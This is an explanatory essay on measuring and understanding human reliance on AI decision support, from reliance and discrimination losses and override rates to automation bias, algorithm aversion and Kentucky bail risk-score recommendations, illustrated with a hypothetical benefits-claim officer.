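A change to a system can also improve one figure while worsening the other. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations using examples led to higher relative AI reliance than explanations listing the important features of a case, but to lower relative self-reliance than no explanation. Reporting only one of these results could make the same explanations look like a success or a failure.

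A single score for appropriate reliance can rise even if people get no better at telling correct advice from incorrect. If most of the advice is right, people can increase their share of appropriate responses by following more of it indiscriminately. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons, but found no sign that they helped people distinguish correct advice from incorrect. People overrode incorrect advice in 40.0% of trials without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be chance.

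### How often and how well

Hale was right in 83 claims, but she would have been right in 85 if she had accepted every recommendation. Her two percentages do not make this shortfall obvious. Guo and colleagues' framework separates two possible reasons for such a shortfall. An official may follow the AI too often or too rarely overall, or she may follow it in the wrong cases.

They compare the official with an ideal decision-maker who sees the case, the official's first judgement and the AI's advice, and picks whichever of the two is more likely to be right. The comparison uses four scores, which here are counts of right decisions.

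The baseline is the better of two scores, one from always trusting the person and the other from always trusting the AI. For Hale's claims, the baseline is 85, from always trusting the AI. The benchmark is the best score possible when choosing between the two case by case. For Hale's claims, the benchmark is 90 if the files contain enough to settle every disagreement, because both answers are wrong in ten claims. The framework also includes the score an ideal decision-maker would get if she had to follow the AI exactly as often as the official does. Hale follows the AI in 5 of 15 disagreements. With the same limit, an ideal decision-maker would follow the AI in five disagreements where it is right and keep the five initial answers that were right, for a score of 85. Hale scores 83.

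The gap between 90 and 85 is her reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too rarely. The gap between 85 and 83 is her discrimination loss, which comes from choosing the wrong claims on which to follow it. Guo and colleagues divide each loss by the gap between the baseline and the benchmark, here 5, which gives 1.0 and 0.4. The table shows the losses as numbers of claims and adds a third officer, Pike, who follows the AI in six of the ten disagreements where it is right and four of the five where it is wrong.

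| Officer | Disagreements in which the officer follows the AI | Right decisions | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hale | 5 of 15 | 83 | 5 | 2 |
| Orme | 5 of 15 | 77 | 5 | 8 |
| Pike | 10 of 15 | 82 | 0 | 8 |

Pike follows the AI exactly as often as she should. She needs a way to recognise the software's mistakes, and a warning against trusting computers too much would not help her. Hale would gain more from learning how accurate the software is.

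This distinction changed the interpretation of a well-known experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered multiple-choice questions from an American law school admission test with an AI of about their own ability. Explanations did not improve the results, and the original researchers suspected that the explanations made people rely on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that participants followed the AI more often than was ideal, but that this lowered their performance very little. Most of the shortfall came from following it on the wrong questions. In a reanalysis of another experiment, on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from consulting them, so the experiment could hardly have shown people and AI doing better together than the AI alone.

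The benchmark is the weakest part of the method. Hale's benchmark of 90 is valid only if a perfect reader of the files could settle all 15 disagreements. If nothing in the files distinguished the software's five mistakes from its ten right answers, the best policy would be to follow the software every time, and nobody could fairly blame an officer for accepting the five bad recommendations. Guo and colleagues use a similarly generous benchmark for their main results, since they assume a perfect decision-maker could have known the outcomes in the data. They checked their conclusions with a stricter version that groups similar cases together.

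Someone also has to decide how serious each kind of mistake is. Counting right decisions gives the same weight to wrongly taking £30 a week from Mrs Doyle as to wrongly paying it to her. The framework allows other scoring rules, and a council that gave more weight to wrongful cuts might rank a different officer highest.

### Asking people what they think of the system

Researchers measure attitudes, including acceptance, with questionnaires that ask people whether they trust a system or would be willing to use it. Schemmer and colleagues asked participants how far they agreed with statements such as "In my opinion, the AI is trustworthy." In *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026) asked 134 industrial decision-makers how willing they would be to rely on a chatbot or a dashboard for later tasks. They call this "intended reliance" and distinguish it from what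 people actually do with advice.

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people relied on AI appropriately. They conclude that impressions such as trust and confidence do not necessarily show whether a person's reliance is appropriate. For example, a person may trust a system simply because it tends to agree with her. The review excluded studies that measured only trust, so it does not show how closely trust and behaviour are related in general.

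*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports one experiment in which the correlation between how much people said they relied on an AI and how often they followed its recommendations was 0.43, so their answers accounted for about 18% of the variation in their behaviour. A council could learn something from asking its officers how much they rely on an AI, but it could not use their answers to identify the ones who confirm every recommendation. In the first apartment experiment, people who saw the workings of a simple model said they were more confident in its predictions than people who saw a more complex model with its workings hidden, but their price estimates were no closer to the model's.

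Researchers have not settled on a standard behavioural measure either. Of the 22 studies, ten used the older approach that ignores first judgements, ten used Schemmer and colleagues' approach, and two used a third, which classifies all eight combinations of right and wrong first judgements, advice and final decisions. Figliè and colleagues list three criteria researchers have used to decide that people follow AI too often. One is met when people follow the system more often than it is right. Hale meets it, since she agrees with the software 90% of the time and it is right 85% of the time. Another is met when people give up right answers for wrong advice more often than they give up wrong answers for right advice. Hale does not meet this one, since her rates are 20% and 40% respectively.

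Most of this evidence also comes from people with little stake in the decision. Twenty of the 22 studies used lay participants, and seven used a simulated AI. The measures would work equally well with experienced caseworkers, but the percentages might be very different.

### Override rates in working systems

Organisations that already use AI decision support seldom have records of first judgements. They usually have a log of recommendations and final decisions, from which they can calculate an override rate. The override rate (10% for Hale) is 100% minus the agreement rate, so it has the same weakness.

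Override rates are still useful for finding places to investigate. If one officer overrides 12% of recommendations and a colleague with similar claims overrides none in a year, their manager should find out why. A sudden fall in the rate after the council halves a team or introduces a target would also be a warning, particularly if the log shows officers confirming claims in four seconds. If the rate varies by type of claimant, the software may be faulty or the officers may be prejudiced.

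A log can't show whether the overrides were right or the confirmations were careless. One would expect a low override rate both from officers who rubber-stamp bad advice and from attentive officers with excellent software. If a manager set a minimum override rate to prove that people were in control, officers would probably override more often, sometimes at random to meet the quota.

Even finding out which overrides were right can be difficult, because the decision may prevent anyone from observing the outcome needed to judge it. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. If a judge requires bail, for example, the court can't learn whether the defendant would have missed a hearing if released without it.

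### Withholding the advice at random

A council could measure the software's influence by hiding its recommendation on a random selection of claims. The two groups would be alike on average, so any difference in the officers' decisions larger than chance would produce must come from seeing the recommendation. The council would then have an estimate of the software's influence on claims in general, but it still would not know what Pritchard would have done with Mrs Doyle's claim.

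Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analyse a trial of this kind in Dane County, Wisconsin. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) had used part of the trial's data to develop earlier methods in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*. The trial randomised whether the judge at a bail hearing saw a risk-scoring tool's recommendation, which was either cash bail or release without a deposit. The judge's decision matched the recommendation in 75.5% of cases when the judge saw it and 69.9% when the judge did not, so most of the agreement did not depend on seeing it. Seeing the recommendation increased agreement by an estimated 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0, which gives a plausible range of roughly 2 to 10 points.

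The judge overrode the tool's recommendation in 24.5% of the cases where the judge saw it. This rate alone is not evidence that the judge resisted the tool. Even without any resistance, the decisions would have differed from the recommendation in about 30% of cases because the judge and the tool assessed people differently.

Random assignment also solves part of the selective labels problem. Suppose two groups of 100 defendants each contain the same unknown number, N, who would attend court if released without bail. The judge releases 60 of these N without bail in the first group and, with the tool's advice, 64 in the second. The judge therefore needlessly imposes bail on N − 60 defendants in the first group and N − 64 in the second, a difference of four whatever N is. Ben-Michael and colleagues use this kind of reasoning to compare the judge's error rates with and without the advice. This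 works only if defendants do not know whether the judge saw a recommendation, since knowing might change how they behave.

A trial of this sort can underestimate influence if the same official handles both groups of cases. She may learn what the software tends to recommend from the cases where she sees its advice, and apply that to the rest. Giving the software to some offices and not others would reduce this problem, but a clear result would require many offices. A trial also can't detect influence that affects both groups, as when the software has already selected which claims get a review.

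### Comparing cases on either side of a cutoff

If an organisation will not withhold advice at random, a cutoff in its software may serve nearly as well. Suppose the council's software recommends cutting an award whenever the risk score is 80 or more. Claims that score 79 and 80 should be almost identical, but only those at 80 come with a recommendation to cut. If officers cut 30% of awards at 79 and 42% at 80, the recommendation probably accounts for the extra 12 percentage points. In practice, researchers would use the trends on each side of the cutoff to estimate the jump between them. Ben-Michael and colleagues list several studies that use such thresholds, and others that use the introduction of an algorithm in different places at different times.

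The comparison fails if something else changes at 80. For example, the council might send every claim scoring 80 or more to a senior officer, who would have been stricter anyway. It also fails if staff can adjust the data they enter to keep a claimant they sympathise with at 79.

The estimate applies only to claims near the cutoff, where officers are likely to be least sure of the answer. The effect might be very different for a claim that scores 98. If officers see the score as well as the recommendation, the jump measures only what the recommendation adds. An officer who is equally alarmed by a 79 and an 80 would show no jump, even if the officer had based both decisions on the score.

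## Why people follow or reject AI advice

A council could learn from a good trial that its software changes one decision in ten and still not know why its officers defer to it. They may defer because they lack information, like the official in Aghion and Tirole's model, or because of automation bias, which leads people to defer even when they have that information. Psychologists have also studied the opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, in which people avoid an algorithm even though it performs better than the alternative.

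*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) summarises earlier research which found that complicated tasks and time pressure may make automation bias worse, and that people who have to answer to others for their decisions are less prone to it. Pritchard would be at some risk, because he has sixty claims to clear before lunch and there is little chance that anyone will ask him about them.

### Deferring to the machine or to the advice

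Pritchard shows automation bias if he confirms the cut even though the son's tenancy agreement is open in front of him, or if he misses an obvious mistake in a claim because the software didn't flag it. But he might have followed a colleague's bad advice just as readily, in which case his error has little to do with the computer.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) tested whether people in the Netherlands were more inclined to follow an algorithm's advice than a human expert's. Participants received a prediction about a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about that teacher. Some read that the prediction came from an algorithm, others that it came from a human expert. Participants were no more inclined to follow the algorithm than the expert in either the first experiment (605 people) or the second (904 people).

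The second experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more willing to follow a prediction that a teacher would perform poorly when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc use the term "selective adherence" for this tendency to follow advice more when it matches a stereotype.

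Selective adherence can produce discrimination even if the software treats everyone alike. Suppose a program wrongly recommends cutting the awards of ten claimants from the majority and ten from a minority. An officer notices and overrides six of the mistakes about the majority but only two about the minority. All eight overrides are correct, but four majority claimants and eight minority claimants wrongly lose money. An auditor who checked only the software, or only whether each override was correct, would miss the discrimination.

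Selective adherence did not appear in a third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants. The experiment took place shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, in which Dutch authorities had relied on an algorithm with discriminatory results. The researchers suggest that the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but civil servants may also have already been less prone to selective adherence than the general public.

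### Greek teachers and a wrong mark

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports an experiment in Greece that did find teachers deferring more to a machine, though only for errors in one direction. Each of the 1,339 teachers saw a pupil's exercise marked 5 out of 10 and read that either a colleague or an AI grader had given the mark. The mark was always wrong, and a checklist beside the exercise made this easy to see by showing which of the five answers were right. Some teachers saw an exercise with four right answers, which should have been marked 8, and the rest saw one with a single right answer, which should have been marked 2.

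Each teacher then entered the mark they thought the work deserved, and the researchers measured how far it was from the fair one.

| Suggested mark of 5 | Fair mark | Average distance from fair mark, colleague's label | Average distance from fair mark, AI label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 8 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Too lenient | 2 | 1.9 | 1.8 |

When a suggested mark was too harsh, teachers corrected it less if they believed it came from an AI rather than a colleague. After adjusting for the teachers' subject, county and background, Goulas et al. put the difference at 0.30 of a mark, or 22% of the correction teachers made when the mark was labelled as a colleague's. Without adjustment, the difference was 0.20 of a mark, or about 14%.

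Both figures are small compared with the 1.4 marks of error that remained when teachers thought a colleague had done the grading. Some of that error probably arose because the suggested mark of 5 influenced teachers, whoever they thought had given it. But no group marked the work without a suggestion, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the suggestion from that of strict teachers who would have given a low mark anyway.

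When the suggested mark was too lenient, the label made no clear difference, but the estimate is imprecise. The plausible range runs from 0.63 of a mark less error under the AI label to 0.41 more, which includes the 0.30 that the researchers found for harsh marks. A combined analysis did show a significant difference between the harsh and lenient cases, which is better evidence that the direction of the error matters than the lack of a clear effect for lenient marks.

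If the pattern holds elsewhere, human reviewers would be less likely to correct a machine's mistake against the person affected, such as Mrs Doyle's wrongful cut, than a similar mistake by a colleague. However, teachers left more error in the lenient marks than in the harsh ones under both labels.

The researchers suggest that a strict AI grader looked competent. Teachers rated the grader on its ability and four other qualities, and in the researchers' analysis the ability ratings account for 73% of the label's effect on harsh marks. But the teachers gave these ratings after choosing a mark, so some may have been justifying their choice. They also rated the AI's ability below a colleague's in both the harsh and the lenient case, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they deferred to its competence.

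Teachers accepted harsh marks more readily from the AI than from a colleague, even though they were, on average, against AI grading. On a scale from −5 to +5, their average willingness to let AI grade was −1.03, and their average rating of its ethical acceptability was −1.33. When they explained their reservations in their own words, three in four comments were about moral blind spots, such as an AI's inability to allow for illness or trouble at home.

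Individual attitudes may still matter. The label had its clearest effect on teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree, taught humanities or felt confident with technology, although the differences between some of these groups and the rest could be due to chance. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues found that people's attitudes to AI predicted how many of its errors they missed better than any demographic characteristic did, and that sceptics caught more. A council that appoints its keenest users of AI to check the software may therefore miss more errors.

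The checklist makes the result more worrying in one respect, because it gave these teachers the answer. It also makes the task unlike ordinary marking, in which a teacher has to work out which answers are right. Goulas and colleagues accept that tiredness and ambiguity could make teachers rely more on the AI or trust their own judgement more.

### Losing confidence after a mistake

The Greek teachers saw one mark and knew nothing of the grader's record. People who have seen an algorithm at work can react quite differently. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies in which participants saw forecasts by an algorithm, a human, both or neither. They then chose whether their pay would depend on the algorithm's future forecasts or the human's.

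*Algorithm Aversion* reports that people who had seen an algorithm make forecasts had less confidence in it, and were less likely to choose it over an inferior human forecaster, than people who had not. This was true even of those who had seen it outperform the human. The researchers attribute this to people losing confidence faster in an algorithm than in a person after seeing both make the same mistake.

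Suppose a program misjudges 20 claims in 100 and an experienced officer misjudges 30. Anyone who works with the program for a month will see it fail repeatedly. If its users forgive the officer's mistakes but not the program's, they will go back to the officer. They may feel that they have learned from experience, but the switch will add ten mistakes in every 100 claims.

This conflicts less directly with the evidence of automation bias than it seems to, because Dietvorst and colleagues asked people to choose a forecaster for a whole series of forecasts, whereas Goulas and colleagues asked them to correct a single mark. An officer who would choose to stop using the software may still confirm its next recommendation.

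Some people neither follow AI advice too much nor reject it too readily. In *Human Response to an AI-Based Decision Support System* (Solans, Beretta and colleagues, 2022), more than 400 people played an online game in which they chose 25 of 1,024 map squares to drill for oil. Software of high, medium or low accuracy suggested where to drill, and players followed it roughly as much as its accuracy warranted. Their answers to a questionnaire afterwards were less sensitive to its accuracy than their choices in the game, so they seem to have judged the software better while playing than when asked about it.

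Several features of the game probably helped. Players learned how much oil a square held as soon as they clicked it, so they could compare each suggestion with its result. They also had no professional pride at stake and little to lose. Pritchard rarely learns whether £80 was the right award unless the claimant appeals, and by then he may have forgotten the claim.

Experts can also misuse advice in a way that neither term describes well. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' average performance, although extra information about the case's context did. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight. They also treated the AI's prediction and their own information as statistically independent, in effect counting some of the evidence twice.

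Suppose a patient has a 50% chance of having a disease. A radiologist sees a shadow on the scan and raises the probability to 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. The AI also gives 80%. If the two had used entirely separate evidence, she could multiply the odds to get 16 to 1, or about 94%. But if the AI is responding to the same shadow, its agreement adds nothing and the probability is still 80%. A radiologist who ignores the overlap will be overconfident whenever the AI agrees with her. A general instruction to trust the AI more, or to trust it less, would not fix this, because she needs to know what evidence the AI used that she did not.

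### Settling for a small adjustment

Organisations that believe in their algorithms have an interest in overcoming people's aversion to them. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) looked for a way to do this. They paid people for accurate forecasts and let them choose between their own forecasts and those of an imperfect algorithm built by experts. Some people could use the algorithm's forecasts only as they stood, while others could adjust them, in some cases only slightly.

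People were considerably more willing to choose the algorithm if they could adjust it, and their forecasts were better as a result. The size of the permitted adjustment made little difference, so people seem to have wanted some control over the forecasts, even if only a little. Those who could adjust the algorithm were also more satisfied with the process and thought more highly of the algorithm.

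This finding looks less benign when applied to Mrs Doyle's claim. Suppose the council lets Pritchard change any recommended award by up to £5 a week. The software recommends £80. He reads the file and sees that she should get £110, but he can only raise the award to £85. He has exercised judgement, the log records an override, and he may think better of the software for having had a say, but Mrs Doyle is still £25 a week short. Pritchard could correct only a sixth of the mistake, and whoever set the £5 limit had more real authority over her award than he did.

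A small power to adjust results can therefore win officers' acceptance without giving them much real authority. A manager who wants officers to stop complaining about a program could easily offer them such a power, then tell the public that trained officers can change every result. The manager may have a good reason to keep the power small. If officers' changes usually make the awards less accurate, a tight limit protects claimants from most of the damage. But the limit also prevents officers from correcting rare, large mistakes, which is the main thing the public would expect a human check to do.

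In an online experiment by Sele and Chugunova (2024), 292 people made predictions after choosing whether to get a recommendation from an algorithm or from an equally accurate participant. One group had to accept the recommendation unchanged, while another could adjust it. People chose the algorithm about two-thirds of the time, and being able to adjust its recommendations raised that share by 7 percentage points. But human involvement made the final predictions less accurate. Participants were less likely to adjust the least accurate recommendations, where they could have helped most.

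Dietvorst and colleagues found that adjustment improved performance, while Sele and Chugunova found that it reduced accuracy, but they were making different comparisons. Suppose the average error is 20 points for people's own forecasts, 10 for the algorithm's, and 12 for the algorithm's after people adjust them. Being able to adjust the forecasts then reduces the error by 8 points for someone who would otherwise have refused the algorithm, but increases it by 2 for someone who would have used it anyway. An organisation whose staff already use its software therefore has much less to gain from allowing small adjustments than one whose staff refuse to use it.

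The purpose of the adjustment also matters. These experiments score everyone on accuracy, and the algorithm usually has the advantage. But a benefits officer may know a fact that is missing from the software's data, such as the contents of a letter. To act on it, she needs the power to make large corrections in a few cases rather than small ones in every case.

### Deciding first, and asking for reasons

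Remedies for over-reliance have had mixed results. Among the experiments they reviewed, Raees and Papangelis counted seven in which an intervention improved appropriate reliance, five in which it made reliance worse and six in which it had no explicit effect.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested "cognitive forcing functions", design features that make it harder to accept an answer without thinking. Some people had to make their own decision before seeing the AI's suggestion, while others had to wait for it or ask to see it. In an experiment with 199 people, these designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions compared with simply showing the AI's answer and an explanation.

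The designs that made people think reduced over-reliance most, but people rated them worst. An organisation that chose its software by asking staff what they liked would therefore tend to reject them. These designs also helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than people who do not, so the officers who most need help could benefit least.

Deciding first has other drawbacks. People are also reluctant to abandon a first answer when the software is right, and that reluctance can entrench a prejudice. Reading the file first also takes time. If Pritchard needed five minutes for each file, his sixty claims would take five hours. If the council introduced the rule without giving him that time, he would probably type in a hasty guess to make the score appear.

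Explanations seem a gentler remedy because they leave officials free to work as they like, but the experiments described earlier mostly found that people given explanations followed the AI more, or in a different pattern, without getting better at telling right advice from wrong. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, draws on a Stanford University analysis that offers a reason. According to that analysis, explanations reduce over-reliance only under certain conditions, especially when using the explanation is easier than doing the task unaided and when people have a real incentive to examine the output.

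By that standard, a chart of twelve weighted factors is of little use to Pritchard, because he would still have to open the file to check whether they were right. A single fact he can check, such as the address the son's bank holds, would help him more. But if his manager counts only cleared claims, he has no incentive to check even that.

### Warning people that the AI may be biased

In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) placed a chart beside each AI recommendation. The chart showed how biased the AI was, which racial group the bias harmed and which features of the case contributed to it. They hoped that seeing it would lead people to treat parole candidates more equally.

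The researchers recruited 48 Americans online, none of them experts in parole, with equal numbers of Black and white men and women. Each participant decided whether to grant parole to people whose profiles came from court data in Broward County, Florida. The researchers copied each criminal history across races and sexes so that neither race nor sex was connected with reoffending. They also fixed the AI's recommendations to be right exactly half the time and produced the charts from random numbers, so the charts contained no information about whether a recommendation was right.

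Participants made some decisions alone, some with a recommendation, and some with a recommendation and a chart. The researchers measured each person's racial bias as the difference in their accuracy between Black and white candidates. On average, this gap fell from 26.6 points when people decided alone to 11.1 with the chart. The gap between male and female candidates fell from 24.5 points to 11.0, although the charts were about race.

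These falls are less impressive than they look because participants judged 8 candidates alone, 16 with a recommendation and 32 with the chart, and gaps based on few cases tend to be large by chance. A person who judges four Black and four white candidates, and gets three right in one group and two in the other, already has a gap of 25 points. The researchers ignored the direction of each person's gap so that opposite biases would not cancel out, but this also stopped random gaps from cancelling out. The last row of the table gives the average gap to expect from people with no racial bias who are right 60% of the time for both groups.

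| | Deciding alone | With recommendation | With recommendation and chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates per participant | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Correct decisions | 60.2% | 59.4% | 59.8% |
| Average racial gap in accuracy | 26.6 points | 16.7 points | 11.1 points |
| Gap expected by chance alone | 27 points | 19 points | 14 points |

The gaps shrink about as much as they would have if the chart had done nothing. Based on the arithmetic, the unequal numbers of candidates seem to have had a significant effect, although Daish and colleagues had concluded from a simulation before the experiment that they would not. Repeating the experiment with the same number of candidates in every condition would settle the question.

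The researchers also report that the share of parole refusals that were correct rose from 45% when people decided alone to 63% with the chart. The 45% is odd, because half of the candidates had reoffended and people deciding alone were right 60% of the time, so more than half of all their refusals must have been correct. The figure probably comes from averaging the scores of individuals who each refused only a few candidates.

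The chart had no clear effect on how often people followed the AI. They agreed with it in 58.9% of cases without the chart and 56.6% with it, a difference that could be due to chance. The chart also made the system harder to use, lowering its usability score from 72.8 to 65.2 out of 100. Participants were right 65% of the time about how biased the AI was and 60% of the time about which group the bias harmed.

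Even without the statistical problem, it would be unwise to apply the result to parole boards. The participants were non-experts who never met a candidate or had to defend a decision. Their AI was also no more accurate than a coin flip, so they lost nothing by ignoring it. Warning professionals about bias in a fairly accurate system could lead them to reject good advice along with bad, and this experiment could not detect that harm.

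### Advice from language models

Most of these experiments gave people a forecast, a mark or a one-line recommendation. A language model can write a page of argument in support of its advice, so the older findings may not apply to language models. The evidence so far suggests that people over-rely on them too, but there is much less evidence on algorithm aversion and the appeal of small adjustments.

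The label on the advice seems to matter little here too. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans AI-written messages about public policies, such as whether colleges should be allowed to pay student athletes. Some participants read that an AI had written the message, and others that a human expert had. *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that the messages moved people's views by almost 10 percentage points and that the labels made no difference, even though most participants believed the labels.

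That fits Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's finding that people followed an algorithm and an expert about equally. It also means that telling officials an AI wrote a text will probably not make them read it more carefully. But opinions about student athletes have no correct answer, so the experiment measured persuasion and could not show whether people were following bad advice.

*AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams* (2026) compared ways of checking whether published research holds up, a task with correct answers. Human teams that had help from general-purpose language models gained no measurable advantage over teams without it, and they detected fewer major errors. Automation bias could explain this if people stopped looking once the model had found nothing wrong. They may also have spent time on the model that they would otherwise have spent on the research.

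Puppart and Aru studied over-reliance on AI advice and whether a warning reduces it. High-school students solved mathematical puzzles with suggestions from ChatGPT, some of which were wrong, and accepted the wrong ones about half the time. Some students had first read a short text about the limitations of language models. The text did not make them accept fewer wrong suggestions, but it made them ignore more of the right ones. The warning seems to have lowered their opinion of ChatGPT without showing them how to recognise its mistakes.

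How a system helps may matter more than warnings do. Spatola says that in his own research, people came to rely more over time on systems that gave direct answers than on systems that supported their own deliberation. When the direct answers later became wrong, people who had come to rely on them were less able to notice even obvious errors. His article gives no figures, so the size of the effect is hard to judge. If he is right, an AI that is usually correct could leave officials badly prepared for its errors, and a short trial of a new system would not reveal the problem.

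None of these experiments tests whether people abandon a language model after seeing it make a mistake, as they did the forecasting algorithm. People may be more forgiving of a chatbot because it can produce an apology and a corrected answer within seconds. This could make the error look like a misunderstanding, even though the same fault is likely to recur.

The findings on small adjustments have also not been tested on drafted text, where they could matter a good deal. Suppose a language model drafts a letter refusing a claim, and an officer softens two sentences and adds the claimant's name. She has full formal authority because she can change every word, and she may feel that the letter is her own work. If she never reconsiders the refusal, her edits change only how it is worded.

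## What judges and caseworkers do with risk scores they may overrule

Most participants in the experiments described so far had little to lose by following bad advice. Judges and child-welfare workers make decisions that can put someone in jail or leave a child in danger. Many of them have worked with risk scores for years, so researchers can study what they do with the scores in real cases. The scores in these studies are statistical and built from court or agency records, not produced by language models, and some are simple enough to add up by hand.

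Much of the evidence is about bail in the United States. Soon after an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant can go home before the trial. If the judge sets money bail, defendants who can't pay it stay in jail. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes the case of Keith White, whom police in Kentucky arrested in 2018 on drug, traffic and gun charges. The judge set bail at $7,500. White could not pay, and he spent 83 days in jail before his trial.

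### A recommendation with no new information

In 2011 Kentucky's risk-scoring tool was a list of twelve yes-or-no questions. A defendant who already had a pending case got 7 points, one without a verified local address for the past year got 2, and one with a previous felony conviction got 1. A total of up to 5 meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate risk, and 14 to 24 high risk. A court officer telephoned the judge without the defendant on the call. The officer described the case and could mention the risk level but not the points, and the judge then decided within a few minutes.

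In June 2011 a new state law recommended release without money bail for every defendant at low or moderate risk, though the scoring did not change. A judge could override the recommendation by giving the officer a reason as short as "flight risk".

Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, uses this change to separate the effect of a recommendation from the effect of the score behind it. A judge who had already heard that a defendant was low risk learned nothing more about him from the recommendation. Yet lenient decisions (those without money bail) rose by about 15 percentage points, from 31%, for low- and moderate-risk defendants compared with high-risk defendants, for whom there was no recommendation. This suggests that recommendations do more than inform judges about risk.

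The law also required officers to tell judges the risk level, which had been optional, so some judges may have been responding to new information. Albright estimated the effect of this information by comparing defendants on either side of each cutoff. The label changes at both the low-to-moderate and moderate-to-high cutoffs, but the recommendation changes only at the second, and only after June 2011.

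| Cutoff | Extra lenient decisions just below the cutoff, before the law | After the law | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low to moderate (label only) | 7.9 points | 9.9 points | 2.0 points |
| Moderate to high (label, plus recommendation after the law) | 6.5 points | 12.7 points | 6.2 points |

Before the law, a "low" label had 80% of the effect it had afterwards, which suggests that judges already considered the risk level in about 80% of cases. After allowing for the other 20%, Albright estimates that the recommendation itself made a lenient decision 4.6 to 6.2 percentage points more likely for defendants near the upper cutoff. Just above that cutoff, 16% of defendants got a lenient decision, so this is a relative increase of roughly 30 to 40%.

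Albright also looked at people arrested for misdemeanours who had no risk factors. Any judge could see without a label that they were low risk, but the share of lenient decisions for this group still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%.

### Protection from blame

Albright's explanation is that the recommendation meant judges faced less serious consequences for mistakes. Everyone can see the mistake when a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, but if she keeps a harmless person in jail, nobody can prove that he would have behaved.

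Suppose a judge thinks there is a 20% chance that a defendant will miss court or commit a crime if she releases him without money bail. She would count the public blame as a loss of 10 on some scale, so releasing him has an expected loss of 2. Money bail has a 50% chance of keeping him in jail, which she counts as a loss of 3, so its expected loss is 1.5, and she sets it. Then the legislature recommends release without money bail. If things go wrong, she can now say that she followed the recommendation, which reduces her loss from blame to 7. The expected loss from releasing him falls to 1.4, so she releases him, although her estimate of his risk has not changed.

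The pattern in Kentucky fits this account, but Albright infers it from the decisions and has no direct measure of what judges feared. Judges may instead have respected the legislature's wishes, or found it easier to follow a recommendation than to give a reason for rejecting it. The data from before the law also cover less than three months. Albright cites Hausman's study of immigration detention, in which release rates halved after the authorities removed release recommendations from a risk tool. That result also fits the account, but the tool's predictions changed at the same time.

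The legislature used the score to pursue a policy of its own. About 90% of defendants were at low or moderate risk, but judges had been releasing only 32% of these defendants without money bail. Albright calculates that the state would have matched the judges' existing practice by recommending leniency only for scores below 4, but it recommended leniency for all scores below 14. Another state could have used the same twelve questions to recommend money bail for most defendants.

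The legislature got only part of what it wanted, because judges still set money bail in roughly half of the cases where the law recommended against it. The effect on the jail population was probably smaller still. The American Constitution Society (2018) reports that the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants rose by 4 points, from 63% to 67%, but would have risen by 37 points if judges had always followed the recommendation. Its figures and Albright's measure different things, since a defendant who pays money bail is also released. Many of the additional lenient decisions may have gone to defendants who would have paid bail anyway.

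### The same recommendation for Black and white defendants

In an earlier version of the paper, Albright (2024) also compares the law's effect on Black and white defendants. Before the law, judges made lenient decisions for similar shares of low- and moderate-risk defendants in both groups. The recommendation then raised the share for both, but the rise was 17.5 percentage points among white defendants and only 9.4 points among Black ones.

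Albright estimates that the gap would have been 3.3 points even if judges had followed every recommendation, because a larger share of Black defendants had high scores and so got no recommendation. The actual gap across all defendants was 9.3 points, so most of it came from how judges used their discretion.

Most of the racial difference seems to come from which judges defendants came before, rather than from individual judges following the recommendation for white defendants and ignoring it for Black ones. When Albright compared defendants who came before the same judge, about three-quarters of the difference disappeared, and the rest could have been due to chance. The judges who responded least to the law tended to work in counties with more Black defendants.

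Suppose two judges each have 100 defendants and make lenient decisions for 30% of them. Judge Abbott has 5 Black defendants and 95 white ones, while Judge Barlow has 50 of each. After the law takes effect, Abbott raises her rate to 50% for everyone, and Barlow changes nothing. Overall, about 43% of white defendants now get a lenient decision, compared with 32% of Black defendants. Neither judge treats anyone differently because of race, so an auditor who examined each judge separately would find nothing wrong.

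This differs from the selective adherence in the Dutch experiments, where the same people followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype. Training judges to recognise their own prejudices would do little to narrow a gap that comes from differences between courts. A stronger recommendation might narrow it if the less responsive judges followed it more often. It is unclear why they responded less. Albright suggests that a recommendation may give judges less political cover in racially mixed places, but the 2025 version of the paper omits the analysis of race.

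### When judges have aims that the score leaves out

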